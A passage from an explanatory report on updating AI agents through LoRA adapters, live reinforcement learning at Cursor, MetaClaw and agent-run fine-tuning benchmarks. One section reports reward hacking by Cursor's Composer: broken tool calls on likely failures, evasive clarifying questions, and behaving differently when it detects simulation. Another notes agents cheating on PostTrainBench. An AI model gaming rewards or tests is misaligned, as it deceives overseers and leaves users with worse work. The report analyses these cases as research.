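| Insurance claims (8-billion-weight model) | 55 | 1.90 | 2.10 | 4.47 |

In travel booking, the adapted models still reached the end of at least 95% of conversations, but they skipped decisions or left out required information. With GPT-4.1 as a second judge, the gaps were smaller but in the same direction.

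Dennis and colleagues conclude that procedures need changes too complex for an adapter, because even the best possible rank-128 approximation would capture only 43% to 51% of the weight change that full fine-tuning made, measured by its squared size. But full fine-tuning may make many changes that the task doesn't need, so an adapter may not have to reproduce them all. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* cites a study of Llama-2-7B in which full fine-tuning also made high-rank changes, yet rank-256 adapters matched it at instruction following. Dennis and colleagues tried only one learning rate for LoRA, and their adapters started to overfit (to fit the training examples at the expense of new ones) after three passes over the data, so better settings might have closed part of the gap.

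Still, one of their measurements casts doubt on how well the Thinking Machines result applies to agents. On conversations held back from training, the rank-32 adapter had a lower loss than full fine-tuning, 0.81 against 0.89, even though it was much worse at following the procedure. Thinking Machines used loss to compare SFT methods, but a model can predict the wording of most replies and still get wrong the few decisions that determine where a conversation goes. *TimeWarp* (2026) also found that LoRA did much worse than full fine-tuning for web agents at every rank it tested, partly because the adapted agents stopped early with wrong answers. For now, a pipeline that teaches an agent long procedures by SFT should compare an adapter with full fine-tuning on complete tasks before relying on the adapter.

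### Settings that the software has to choose

The learning rate matters most. In *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026), a LoRA adapter for a small Gemma model scored 6.9% on mathematics problems at a rate of 0.000011, 20.5% at 0.00063 and 1.5% at 0.0036. A pipeline that picks a bad rate can therefore produce an adapter that has learned little or a model that no longer works. Lee and colleagues also compared LoRA with nine newer variants. Once they had tuned the learning rate for each method, all ten scored within about 1 to 2 points of one another, so many of the improvements claimed for the variants may come from the choice of rate. Fewer than 30% of the 64 earlier studies they checked had tuned the rate.

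Software can make a reasonable first guess at the learning rate from Thinking Machines' rule, which is to use ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, or about fifteen times for runs under roughly 100 steps. The best rate hardly depends on the adapter's rank, but it rises with the batch size, the number of examples used in each step. In the Gemma experiment, the best rate rose from 0.0002 with 16 examples per step to 0.0011 with 128. It therefore makes sense to fix a small or medium batch size and try several learning rates.

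The adapter needs a high enough rank to store what it learns from the training data. Thinking Machines cites research showing that networks can store about 2 bits per weight, and estimates that memorizing a typical dataset takes around 1 bit per token. The 34-megabyte adapter could therefore memorize roughly 34 million tokens. Ten thousand trajectories with 5,000 model-written tokens each would contain 50 million, so rank 32 would be safer than rank 16. This probably overestimates the rank needed, since an agent doesn't have to memorize its examples word for word. In reinforcement learning, a low rank is usually enough, although Yin and colleagues found that rank 1 limited their models' performance.

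More passes over the data help at first and then cause overfitting. *TimeWarp* got its best results after three passes, and *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* stops after at most two. A pipeline can save a copy of the adapter after each pass, test every copy on examples held back from training, and keep the best. For agents, the test should include full runs of the task as well as the loss, given what Dennis and colleagues found. Full runs take more compute, so a pipeline might first discard the copies with high loss and run the agent only with the rest.

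Cheap training runs make it affordable to try many settings. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites one project that spent about $9 to improve the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-weight model through reinforcement learning with LoRA.

### Adapters without a training run

A hypernetwork is a neural network whose output is the weights of another network. Developers train it once, on many tasks or documents, and it can then produce a new adapter in a single pass, without further training. *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) is an early example. Text-to-LoRA (2025) likewise turns a written description of a task into a LoRA adapter. *vSFT* (2026) points out that this lets people store and edit an adapter as text and generate its weights only when they need them.

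*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to documents. Its hypernetwork reads a document and produces an adapter. For training, the base model answered questions with a document in view, and the hypernetwork was adjusted until the adapted model gave similar answers without seeing the document. In effect, the hypernetwork learned to imitate the result of training a separate adapter on each document.

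On a test with long documents, Doc-to-LoRA took 0.2 seconds per document and reached 86% of the score that the base model got with the document in its prompt. Training an adapter on 25 generated questions about each document took 465 seconds and reached 75% of that score. With an adapter, the model no longer has to keep the document in its working memory, which shrank from more than 12 gigabytes to less than 50 megabytes for a text of 128,000 tokens. Text-to-LoRA was just as fast as Doc-to-LoRA but couldn't store the documents' facts, because its training had focused on tasks. Charakorn and colleagues also suggest that Doc-to-LoRA may have learned to treat every later question as being about the document, which would be a drawback for an agent with several jobs.

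*Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) scaled the method up to DeepSeek v4 Flash, a model with 284 billion weights. The researchers tested how well the model could reproduce an unseen document using the adapter made from it, predicting each token from the correct preceding ones. For documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the model got 84.9% of tokens right, compared with 63.4% without an adapter. At 8,192 tokens, longer than any document in training, the advantage had almost disappeared. At 16,384 tokens, accuracy was only 22% to 25%, far below the base model's. An automated pipeline that fed in a long manual would still get an adapter file that loads normally, so it needs a length limit as well as a test. The researchers have not yet tested whether the adapters help the model answer questions or perform tasks.

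There is some early work on agents. Agents normally reread written skill instructions at every step. Devine and colleagues describe LatentSkill, which turns these instructions into adapters and did better than keeping them in the prompt. *vSFT* uses a hypernetwork to update an agent's weights during a task in response to a supervisor's comments.

Another shortcut is to mix existing adapters. *LoRA Fine-Tuning Without GPUs* (Arabpour, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Kratsios, 2025) started with 502 adapters for one Mistral model. For each new dataset, the software compared it with the datasets used to train those adapters and took a weighted average of the adapters. This takes a few minutes on an ordinary processor. On ROUGE-L, the measure of overlap described earlier, the base model scored 0.192, the best mixing method 0.520 and adapters trained on a GPU 0.746. Mixing gave more than half of the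 improvement that GPU training did, but it probably does this only if some of the existing adapters were trained on something close to the new task.

### From a file to a running service

Before an adapter goes into service, the pipeline should register it by recording the exact version of the base model, the matrices that the adapter changes, the rank and α, the training data and the settings. Small omissions can break an adapter. For example, the adapters that Devine and colleagues generate multiply BA by α instead of the usual α/r. For a 4,096-token document the rank is 144, so a server that applied α/r would make the adapter 144 times too weak.

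A server can run many adapters on one copy of the base model because the adapted output splits into two parts:

W'x = Wx + (α/r)BAx

The server computes Wx for a whole batch of requests together, then adds the small second part for each request using that request's adapter. S-LoRA, a research system published in 2024, used this approach to serve thousands of adapters, keeping them in main memory and copying them to the GPU when a request needed them. Widely used open-source servers such as vLLM and SGLang can now serve multiple adapters too. vLLM can also load a new adapter without a restart, if the operator has enabled this.

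Shekar and Krishnan served their library of 30 adapters from one vLLM server on a single GPU, with an average response time of about 3.5 seconds. Switching between adapters took less than a millisecond. They compared keeping adapters on the GPU, keeping them in ordinary memory and loading them on demand. The choice changed the total response time by less than 5%, because most of that time was spent generating text.

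Each request also has to reach the right adapter. If every customer or job has its own, the application can name it in the request. If they share a library of adapters, the system has to choose one. Shekar and Krishnan gave the base model a short description of each adapter and let it pick. It made an acceptable choice for 98.3% of 60 test questions, compared with 31.7% for keyword matching. Some questions had more than one acceptable choice, and the researchers selected the questions by hand, so real traffic may be harder. The model was less reliable when nothing in a request indicated the skill it needed. For instance, one adapter translates questions into a database language, but a plain question about a painter's student doesn't mention databases. The model sometimes picked an adapter for a similar-looking but different task. Shekar and Krishnan leave open whether the method would work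 with hundreds of overlapping adapters.

Alternatively, the pipeline can merge the adapter by computing W' once and storing it in place of W. A merged model runs exactly as fast as the base model, and a later round of training can start from it. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* merges the adapter between SFT and GRPO. But a merged model is a complete model, so it can't share a server's copy of the base model with other adapters. Because of rounding, subtracting the adapter later may not restore the original weights exactly, so the pipeline should keep an untouched copy of the base model.

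Pipelines that constantly produce adapters may also need to combine them. *Latent Merger* (2026) describes two methods for this. KMerge stores a limited number of adapters and merges similar ones when space runs out, while SLAO merges every new adapter into a single one. Both save space but make it harder to undo a single bad update, so an operator who wants to be able to undo one needs to keep the original adapter files.

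### Updating an agent in the middle of a task

Switching versions is harder for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent may be an hour into a job when the new version arrives. If the server switches immediately, the new version has to continue the old one's plan. It may use a different format for notes, or repeat a step, such as sending an email, because it records finished work differently. The simplest solution is to keep each run on the version that started it and send only new runs to the new version. With adapters, this takes little extra memory, because both versions can share the base model. The server can unload the old adapter once its last run ends. For an urgent safety fix, however, the operator may prefer to stop the old runs.

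The server should also record which version produced each step. This record is needed for tracing mistakes and for GRPO training, because ρ compares a token's new probability with its probability under the version that generated it. If a run mixes two versions and the log records only one, ρ will be wrong for part of the run.

Switching adapters also affects the server's cache. To avoid processing the whole conversation again at every step, a server stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for the text the model has already read. These results depend on the weights, and even an adapter that doesn't modify the key and value matrices changes their inputs in later layers. After a switch, the server has to process the full history again, which could mean tens of thousands of tokens for a long run. If it reuses the old cache, it combines results from two models, and the output may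 be subtly wrong without any error message. This could happen if a pipeline overwrites an adapter under the same name and the server identifies cached results only by that name. Giving every version its own name avoids the problem.

The same overhead arises when an agent switches between specialist adapters during a task. Shekar and Krishnan's design reduces it by having the base model control the task. The base model sends a specialist a short sub-question, and only the specialist's answer goes back into the main history.

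### When the base model is replaced

An adapter stores a change to one particular set of weights. If a new base model has matrices of a different size, the old adapter won't load. If the sizes match but the developer has trained the weights further, the adapter will load, but its effect can't be known without testing. The server should therefore compare the base-model version in the adapter's record with the version it is running, and refuse to load the adapter if they differ.

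Researchers are looking for ways to carry adapters over to new base models. Devine and colleagues describe PorTAL, a 2026 system that stores what it learns about a task in a form that doesn't depend on the base model. For a new model, it retrains only a thin connecting part and recovers about 98% of the improvement that an adapter trained from scratch would give. Its tests covered models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. Devine and colleagues' own hypernetwork works similarly. They trained most of it on models with 1 to 3 billion weights and then fitted it to the 284-billion-weight model, but the final fitting still took 64 high-end GPUs about three days.

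Most pipelines will have to retrain their adapters when the base model changes, so the record should include the training data and settings. The electrical-drawings adapter took 21 minutes to go from web pages to finished file. At that rate, rebuilding 30 adapters on one GPU would take about ten and a half hours, not counting testing. SFT examples can usually be reused with the new model, but reinforcement learning needs fresh attempts because the earlier ones came from the old model.

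## How much sooner can an agent be updated, and what is gained?

Automated pipelines have cut the time between updates from months to hours, and one research system trains a new adapter in under two minutes. Pipelines usually spend most of their time waiting for enough feedback rather than training, so services with many users can update fastest. The one company that has published results for frequent updates to a live agent's weights reports improvements of 2% to 10%. Benchmark experiments show larger gains, but some of these come from changing the agent's written instructions or memory, which needs no training.

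### Where the time goes

An update involves collecting data, training, testing and deploying. If training needs n examples and users generate r usable ones per hour, collecting them takes n/r hours. The AI code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day, or 10,000 about every two seconds. NVIDIA's internal assistant, described earlier, received 1,224 ratings in three months. At that rate, collecting 10,000 would take about two years.

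Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that it took 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a new version of Tab and collect the data for the next training step. Tab is not an agent, because it only offers one suggestion at a time, but Cursor later used a similar method for its coding agent.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a full update cycle for Cursor's coding agent, Composer, takes about five hours. They don't break this down, but they say that Composer gets a user's reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview with Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied computing infrastructure, gives timings for training on simulated tasks. One training step takes 5 to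 15 minutes, sending the new weights to another data centre usually takes less than a minute, and loading them interrupts the server for about 30 seconds. The loop that learns from real users takes larger steps, so its training may be slower. But Cassano said that this loop's GPUs sit idle for long periods, which suggests that collecting feedback and testing take up most of the five hours.

Cursor deploys updates quickly even though it updates all the weights rather than an adapter. Composer 2 is based on Kimi K2.5, an open model with 1.04 trillion weights. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), each training step changes the weights so little that the compressed difference is a few gigabytes. An adapter would be smaller, but it would shorten a five-hour cycle by only a minute or two.

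An agent with a single user has to wait much longer for data. In *MetaClaw*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a personal assistant that trains a LoRA adapter from its owner's tasks. They expect weight updates to lag behind changes to its instructions "by days or longer". Self-Direction, the system in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026), avoids the wait by training a separate adapter after each failed task. Training each one takes about 1.5 minutes on a single high-end GPU, not counting the time to write the examples.

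| System | Collecting data | Training | Testing | Deploying | Probably slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical-drawings adapter | Part of 21 minutes | Part of 21 minutes | None | Linking a file | Unknown |
| Self-Direction | One failure, then up to 24 written examples | 1.5 minutes | Retrying the task | Loading an adapter | Writing examples or retrying |
| Cursor Tab | 1.5 to 2 hours, including deployment | Not published | Not published | Included under collecting | Collecting and deploying |
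| Cursor Composer | Reactions within an hour, but billions of tokens needed | Part of 5 hours | Part of 5 hours | About 2 minutes | Collecting and testing |
| MetaClaw | Days or longer | Minutes to hours | None in the published algorithm | A brief interruption | Collecting |

Adding GPUs can't shorten every step of an update. If an agent's typical job takes four hours, a test that includes complete jobs takes at least four hours, however many run in parallel. Longer jobs also delay feedback. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to return to the user only every few hours, which would make feedback rarer but clearer, because the user would be judging finished work. Cassano said that Cursor was trying to shorten its update interval but would eventually have to lengthen it as jobs get longer.

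### Cursor's five-hour loop

Tab provides a simple example of how a company can turn user behaviour into a training signal. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can give the model a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

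0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so the model learns to make no suggestion when the chance is below 25%. Cursor's actual formula also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether more might follow. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% increase is relative, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and dismissed fewer.

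Cursor's editor records how users respond to the current version of Composer. Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, which it uses to adjust all the model's weights. It then runs the new version through tests that include CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' working sessions. If there are no significant regressions, Cursor deploys the new version and starts collecting data again.

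Cursor releases versions this often because it wants on-policy data, which comes from the same version of the model that it is training. The training method estimates which weight changes would raise the average reward, and that estimate is only valid for actions chosen by the current model. After an update, the existing data describes what the previous version did, so Cursor has to deploy the new version to get on-policy data from real users. Jackson and colleagues add that training on older data would make the model more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

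Learning from live requests is also noisier than learning from simulated tasks. In a simulation, the model can try the same task 16 or 128 times, and GRPO can compare the attempts. A user makes a request once and sees one response, which leaves GRPO with nothing to compare. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of this kind of training for code completion. It replaces GRPO with a method that needs only one response per request, but the updates have more random variation. Cursor handles the noise with large batches, which again favours companies with a lot of traffic.

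Cursor measured the benefit with an A/B test, giving some users the new version and others the old one. For Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the underlying rates, the margins of error or the number of updates that produced these changes.

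Effects this small take a lot of data to detect. Suppose half of all edits normally stay in the code. Detecting a relative rise of 2.28%, from 50% to 51.14%, would take about 30,000 edits per group, assuming a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real effect. If a single five-hour update produced a tenth of that rise, detecting it would take about three million edits per group. The operators of even a large service may therefore be unable to tell whether one update helped before the next one replaces it.

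Most of Composer's ability comes from slower training, and Dzhulgakov called live training the "cherry on top". Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0% on CursorBench. Composer 2, made by training Kimi K2.5 further on code and with reinforcement learning on simulated tasks, scored 61.3%. Cassano said live training can't create a good model from scratch, because people won't use a bad model and so won't provide feedback.

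After Cursor published these figures, SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product became Grok Build on 30 November and kept its agent harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. The A/B results may not describe the current product because they are for Composer 1.5, which is older than Composer 2.

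### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in which Composer learned to get better rewards without doing better work. In the first, the pipeline threw away any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Training therefore penalized ordinary failures but not invalid calls, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls in the data as negative examples.

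In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on its edits, so it was never penalized for code it didn't write. The Tab formula similarly gives 0 for showing nothing, which is better than the expected reward for a suggestion that will probably be rejected. That suits Tab, which should often show nothing, but a coding agent has to attempt difficult edits. The problem was harder to spot because asking a question is sometimes right. The share of responses with edits would have dropped sharply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward.

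Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more to exploit, because every stage that collects data or converts it into rewards can contain a flaw. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get work done and will be unhappy with it, so each attempt to cheat helps developers find a flaw.

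Their two examples give this argument only weak support. Users must have seen tasks fail when Composer made broken calls, but the pipeline was discarding those examples, so the users' dissatisfaction didn't reach the training data. Cursor found the second hack by monitoring the editing rate, and Jackson and colleagues don't mention any user complaints about it. Engineers can monitor the same rate in a simulation. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes similar discoveries during simulated training, where the model began to write long chains of reasoning in code comments, or to use only the terminal.

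The second hack could also have gone unnoticed in the A/B results. If a model avoids risky edits, a larger share of the edits it does make will probably stay in the code. One of Cursor's tests for Composer 2 checks whether a model edits code when it should only answer a question, and a model that had become too reluctant to edit would do well on it.

Jackson and colleagues also say that if the reward captures what users want, then a higher reward means a better model by definition. This is true, but reward hacking happens when the reward fails to capture this. Users can only react to what they notice, and a reaction within an hour won't reflect a security flaw that someone finds a month later. A model could also learn to write code that looks convincing or to describe its work too favourably, because users might reward either.

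Training on real sessions has the advantage of removing the difference between simulation and production. Cassano said that a model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment and will try tricks there that it doesn't use in production. Real sessions also give the company outcomes that the reward doesn't include, such as whether customers keep using the product. Checking these separately could reveal reward hacking, but users experience the bad behaviour in the meantime.

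### MetaClaw: instructions now, weights later

MetaClaw updates an agent at two speeds. When the agent fails, a language model reads the record of the run and writes a short instruction, such as "make a backup before changing a file." The system stores the instruction and adds it to the agent's prompt when a similar task comes up. This faster update takes seconds and leaves the weights unchanged.

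Meanwhile, MetaClaw collects other runs for training, and a second model scores them. Once MetaClaw has enough runs, it trains a LoRA adapter with GRPO on rented cloud hardware. Because loading new weights briefly interrupts the agent, it waits until the user is likely to be away: during set sleeping hours, after 30 minutes without keyboard or mouse activity, or during a meeting on the user's calendar. If the user comes back, training pauses and resumes later.

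Changing the instructions can make earlier runs misleading as training data. Suppose the agent fails because it overwrites a file, and MetaClaw then adds the instruction about backups. The failed run still has a low score, so training on it would penalize the model for a mistake that the instruction has already fixed. MetaClaw therefore labels each run with the version of the instructions the agent was using, and when the instructions change, it deletes all runs from older versions.

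This rule could leave too little data for training, especially for the agents that fail most and so need it most. Suppose MetaClaw changes the instructions after every k failures, and the agent fails a share q of its tasks. On average, it will complete k(1 − q)/q successful runs between changes. If k is 10, an agent that fails 10% of the time will collect 90 successful runs before the next deletion. At a 30% failure rate it will collect 23, and at 80% only two or three. If training needs 32 runs, only the first of these agents will regularly have enough.

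The problem would be even worse if the instructions changed after every failure, as they did when Xia and colleagues tested MetaClaw without weight updates. An agent that succeeded 40% of the time would then average less than one successful run between deletions. The full system did train in their experiments, so it must have changed its instructions less often or kept some older runs. Their paper is inconsistent about whether older runs are kept. It describes training on runs from several versions of the instructions, but its algorithm deletes all runs from before the current version.

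Keeping older successful runs seems a reasonable solution. The published algorithm already excludes failures from the training data, so training on older successes can't penalize the model for mistakes it no longer makes. It might reinforce some outdated habits, but the pipeline could train on each run together with the instructions the agent had at the time. The pipeline could also change the instructions only once a day, although the agent would then repeat some mistakes until the next change.

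Xia and colleagues tested MetaClaw on a benchmark they wrote, with 934 questions over 44 simulated workdays. Some questions were multiple choice, and others required the agent to produce files that passed every automatic check. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Model and method | Part I: average score | Part I: files passing all checks | Part II: average score | Part II: files passing all checks |
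|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5, unchanged | 21.4 | 2.0 | 21.1 | 18.2 |
| Kimi-K2.5, new instructions | 28.3 | 2.0 | 26.9 | 33.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5, new instructions and weight updates | 40.6 | 16.5 | 39.6 | 51.9 |
| GPT-5.2, unchanged | 41.1 | 14.7 | 44.9 | 58.4 |

In Part I, instructions improved the average score but did not help Kimi-K2.5 produce more files that passed every check. In one task, it had to add a record with four fields to a log. Even with a stored instruction about the time format, it left out one field. After training, it included all four. In Part II, where the tasks mostly depended on following formatting rules, instructions alone nearly doubled the share of files that passed.

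Training also slightly lowered accuracy on the multiple-choice questions as the model became better at working with files. On the hardest days at the end of Part I, all the versions did similarly badly. The benchmark suits this kind of learning because the same few rules, on time formats, backups and file names, keep coming up. Xia and colleagues warn that the size of the gains may not carry over to real use. They also didn't test weight updates without the new instructions, so it is unclear how much training would have achieved by itself.

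### Learning without retraining

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave an agent an external memory and kept its weights fixed. They work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested. The agent handled each of 97 simulated banking requests four times and could search about 700 policy documents. After each attempt, it could save a rule in the form "when this happens, do that".

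Without the memory, Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts. The rate rose to 10.3% when the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, and to 17.0% when it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, improved from 24.8% to 39.7% with corrections.

The agent improved almost entirely on repeated requests. On new requests, it did about as well as it did without the memory, even though the memory often held lessons from many other requests by then. This could still be valuable in customer service, where the same problems recur, but it is weak evidence of broader learning. The corrections were also always right, unlike those in a real company. Even so, the rules did not always prevent repeat failures. After Mistral Large solved a request with the help of corrections, it solved it again on the next attempt only 65% of the time.

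Written lessons have a practical advantage over adapters because other models can use them. With rules saved by Claude Sonnet 5, Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts, more than with its own rules.

Kansal and colleagues compared the two approaches by putting the same kind of lessons into text and into adapters. When their agent fails a task, it works out what went wrong and writes up to 24 short examples of what to do instead. Self-Direction trains an adapter on these examples and has the agent try the task again. It then saves the adapter and can load it when the agent fails a similar task. Each adapter takes up about 85 megabytes for a 27-billion-weight Qwen model.

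The success rate rose from 38.8% to 55.8% on GAIA, a set of 165 research and tool-use tasks. It also rose from 51.7% to 65.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work in a computer terminal, and from 64.4% to 73.3% on Claw-Eval, which covers office tasks. Some of this improvement comes from retrying. The unmodified agent solved 49.7% of the GAIA tasks when given three attempts at each, so the adapters added about 6 points beyond retrying. Putting the lessons in the prompt gave a success rate of 45.5% on GAIA.

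The adapters also helped when the agent encountered tasks it had failed before. With them, it solved 18.9% of 185 such tasks on all three later encounters, compared with 9.7% for the base model with the same number of retries. Loading the wrong adapter made the agent worse than the base model, and one adapter trained on all the lessons was less effective than separate ones. Self-Direction also needs a signal that a task has failed, which a benchmark can provide automatically but a real user may not.

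### When a weight update is worth the cost

If an agent fails because it lacks a fact or a rule, changing its instructions is usually a better first step than updating its weights. The change takes effect immediately and is easy to undo. Tablan and colleagues point out that updating weights requires training equipment and a new round of evaluation and safety checks, and can damage skills the model already has. New instructions also need testing, since a badly worded rule can cause mistakes on other tasks, but they are much easier to inspect than weights.

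Training makes more sense when the agent has the right instructions but doesn't follow them reliably, as with the incomplete log entry in MetaClaw. It can also help when the lessons are too many to fit in the prompt. Kansal and colleagues found that the full records of their agent's failures and reflections on GAIA would have been more than ten times as long as the text the model could read at once.

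A small improvement pays for itself only if the agent handles enough tasks. Suppose an update costs $500, including tests, and raises the success rate by 2 percentage points. If each failure costs $5 of someone's time, the update saves an average of 10 cents per task and breaks even after 5,000 tasks. A service with 100,000 tasks a day would break even in 72 minutes, while one with 100 tasks a day would need 50 days. The smaller service would do better to collect failures for several weeks, fix what it can with instructions, and train an adapter on the mistakes that remain.

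## Can AI agents build and run the pipeline themselves?

AI agents can run a fine-tuning job from start to finish, finding data, writing the training code, fixing it when it crashes and producing a working model. On PostTrainBench, a benchmark for this work, the best agent in March 2026 closed about 36% of the gap between small base models and the versions their makers had tuned. By autumn, another agent had closed about 66%. Agents do best on narrow skills that a program can score. Some cheat to raise their scores, and telling them not to has reduced this only slightly.

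### Ten hours and one GPU

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a small base model, a target test and ten hours on one H100, a high-end GPU. The agent also gets internet access and a script that scores its model, but no training code, data or settings. It must save a trained model in a folder before the time runs out, and it is told never to ask for help.

The four base models have 1.7 to 4 billion weights and come from Alibaba, Google and Hugging Face. The seven tests cover school mathematics, competition mathematics, graduate-level science, short Python programs, creative writing, health advice and function calling, which means writing a tool call with exactly the right arguments. Each agent works on all 28 combinations of model and test.

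In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Google's Gemma-3-4B to write short programs. The base model solved none of the 20 problems in a sample. The agent searched the web for a dataset, wrote a script to train a LoRA adapter by SFT, and added a filter to discard examples that defined any of more than 70 functions from the test. It started training on 203,178 examples, apparently without working out how long that would take, and the job timed out after nearly six hours, 38% of the way through. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and replaced a missing configuration file, and the resulting model scored 28.7%. A final round with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees, plus roughly $25 for the GPU.

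All the agents relied mainly on SFT. Only Anthropic's models used reinforcement learning, always after a round of SFT. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in a third of its tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 in 3%. GPT-5.3 Codex trained adapters in nearly all its tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro updated all the weights in about two-thirds of its tasks. The benchmark's scores therefore combine results from adapters and full fine-tuning.

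PostTrainBench covers three of the six stages of the loop: making data, training and testing. The agent doesn't have to decide whether training is needed, and nobody uses the finished model. The agent also receives a ready-made scoring script, whereas a company may struggle to define what counts as good work. The small models it trains only answer questions or write single tool calls, so the benchmark doesn't show whether an agent can train another agent to do long jobs.

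### How far the scores have risen

The benchmark combines the seven tests into a weighted average. If the base models score b on a test and the makers' own tuned models score t, the test's weight is proportional to 1/(t − b). A point therefore counts for more on tests where the makers gained little. On this scale the base models average 7.5% and the makers' models 51.1%, which means that

(score − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5)

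is the share of the gap that an agent closes, averaged over the seven tests.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%. Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, scored 17.1%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score in the March 2026 paper, 23.2%. *TrainExplorer* (2026), which presents a system for automated training, reprints later results from the benchmark's team: 28.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, 32.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 36.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Stronger models have come out since, so the record is probably higher now.

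Scores from different versions of the benchmark aren't strictly comparable. GPT-5.4's score fell from 20.2% in the March paper to 19.0% in the later list. Its results on four of the seven tests are the same in both to within rounding, so the team probably rescored the same runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 21.6% to 22.0%. Changes this small can't explain a rise of 13 points.

The table shows where the rise came from. All figures are percentages, averaged over the four base models.

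| Test | Base models | Base models with examples in the prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Makers' tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 94.4 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 69.5 | 87.0 |
| Short programs | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 64.0 | 71.5 |
| Graduate science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 36.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 27.4 | 43.3 |
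| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 26.4 | 70.2 |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 29.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 36.2 | 51.1 |

The March result was less impressive than its average suggests. More than a third of Opus 4.6's improvement over the base models came from function calling. Another quarter came from the science test, where the base models often failed to give a valid answer and the trained models did about as well as random guessing (25%). Showing the base models a few worked examples in the prompt, without any training, raised their average to 18.1%. The six tests other than function calling contributed 17.5 points to Opus 4.6's average and 18.0 points to the average of the base models with examples.

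GPT-5.6 Sol got 29.2 points from those six tests, so later agents are clearly doing more than fixing the format of the answers. Rank and colleagues had predicted that agents would reach about 30% fairly easily, mostly by teaching the models to follow instructions. They expected that going much further would need stronger methods, such as reinforcement learning or training on a better model's outputs. The largest shortfalls are still in competition mathematics and creative writing.

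### Why agents beat the makers at function calling

GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own tuned version. An agent trained SmolLM3-3B to score 91%, compared with 84% for Hugging Face's version, even though Hugging Face had trained its model to use tools. Google and Hugging Face used thousands of GPU hours and teams of experts.

They were also solving a harder problem, because Google's model has to chat, reason, write code, handle many languages and refuse dangerous requests, while the agent's model only has to pass one test. Rank and colleagues point out that the agent's model is less general. Function calling also suits a short job, because the base models scored almost zero for not writing calls in the required format, and a model can learn a format from a few thousand examples much faster than it can learn mathematics.

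The comparison is still encouraging for a company that wants an adapter for one job, because an adapter can be narrow if the base model remains available for everything else. But the benchmark doesn't measure what the trained models got worse at.

The test setup also favours the agent. The rules let it read the test questions and score its model on them any number of times, provided it doesn't train on them. If the agent keeps its highest-scoring version, that version will sometimes have scored highest by luck. The competition mathematics test has only 30 questions, so one lucky answer adds 3.3 points.

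### Checking before training

General-purpose agents waste much of their time on avoidable errors, as Opus 4.5 did with its six-hour job. Several research groups have therefore built systems that guide agents through the work.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FT-Dojo*, set 13 tasks in mathematics, patents, chemistry, finance and tables. Their system, FT-Agent, had 12 hours on one GPU to improve Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with at most 2,000 training examples, using SFT with or without an adapter. It plans each attempt from short summaries of the earlier ones, then puts the plan through three checks of increasing cost before full training:

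1. A program looks for syntax errors, missing files and invalid settings.
2. The pipeline processes a small sample, to catch badly formatted data.
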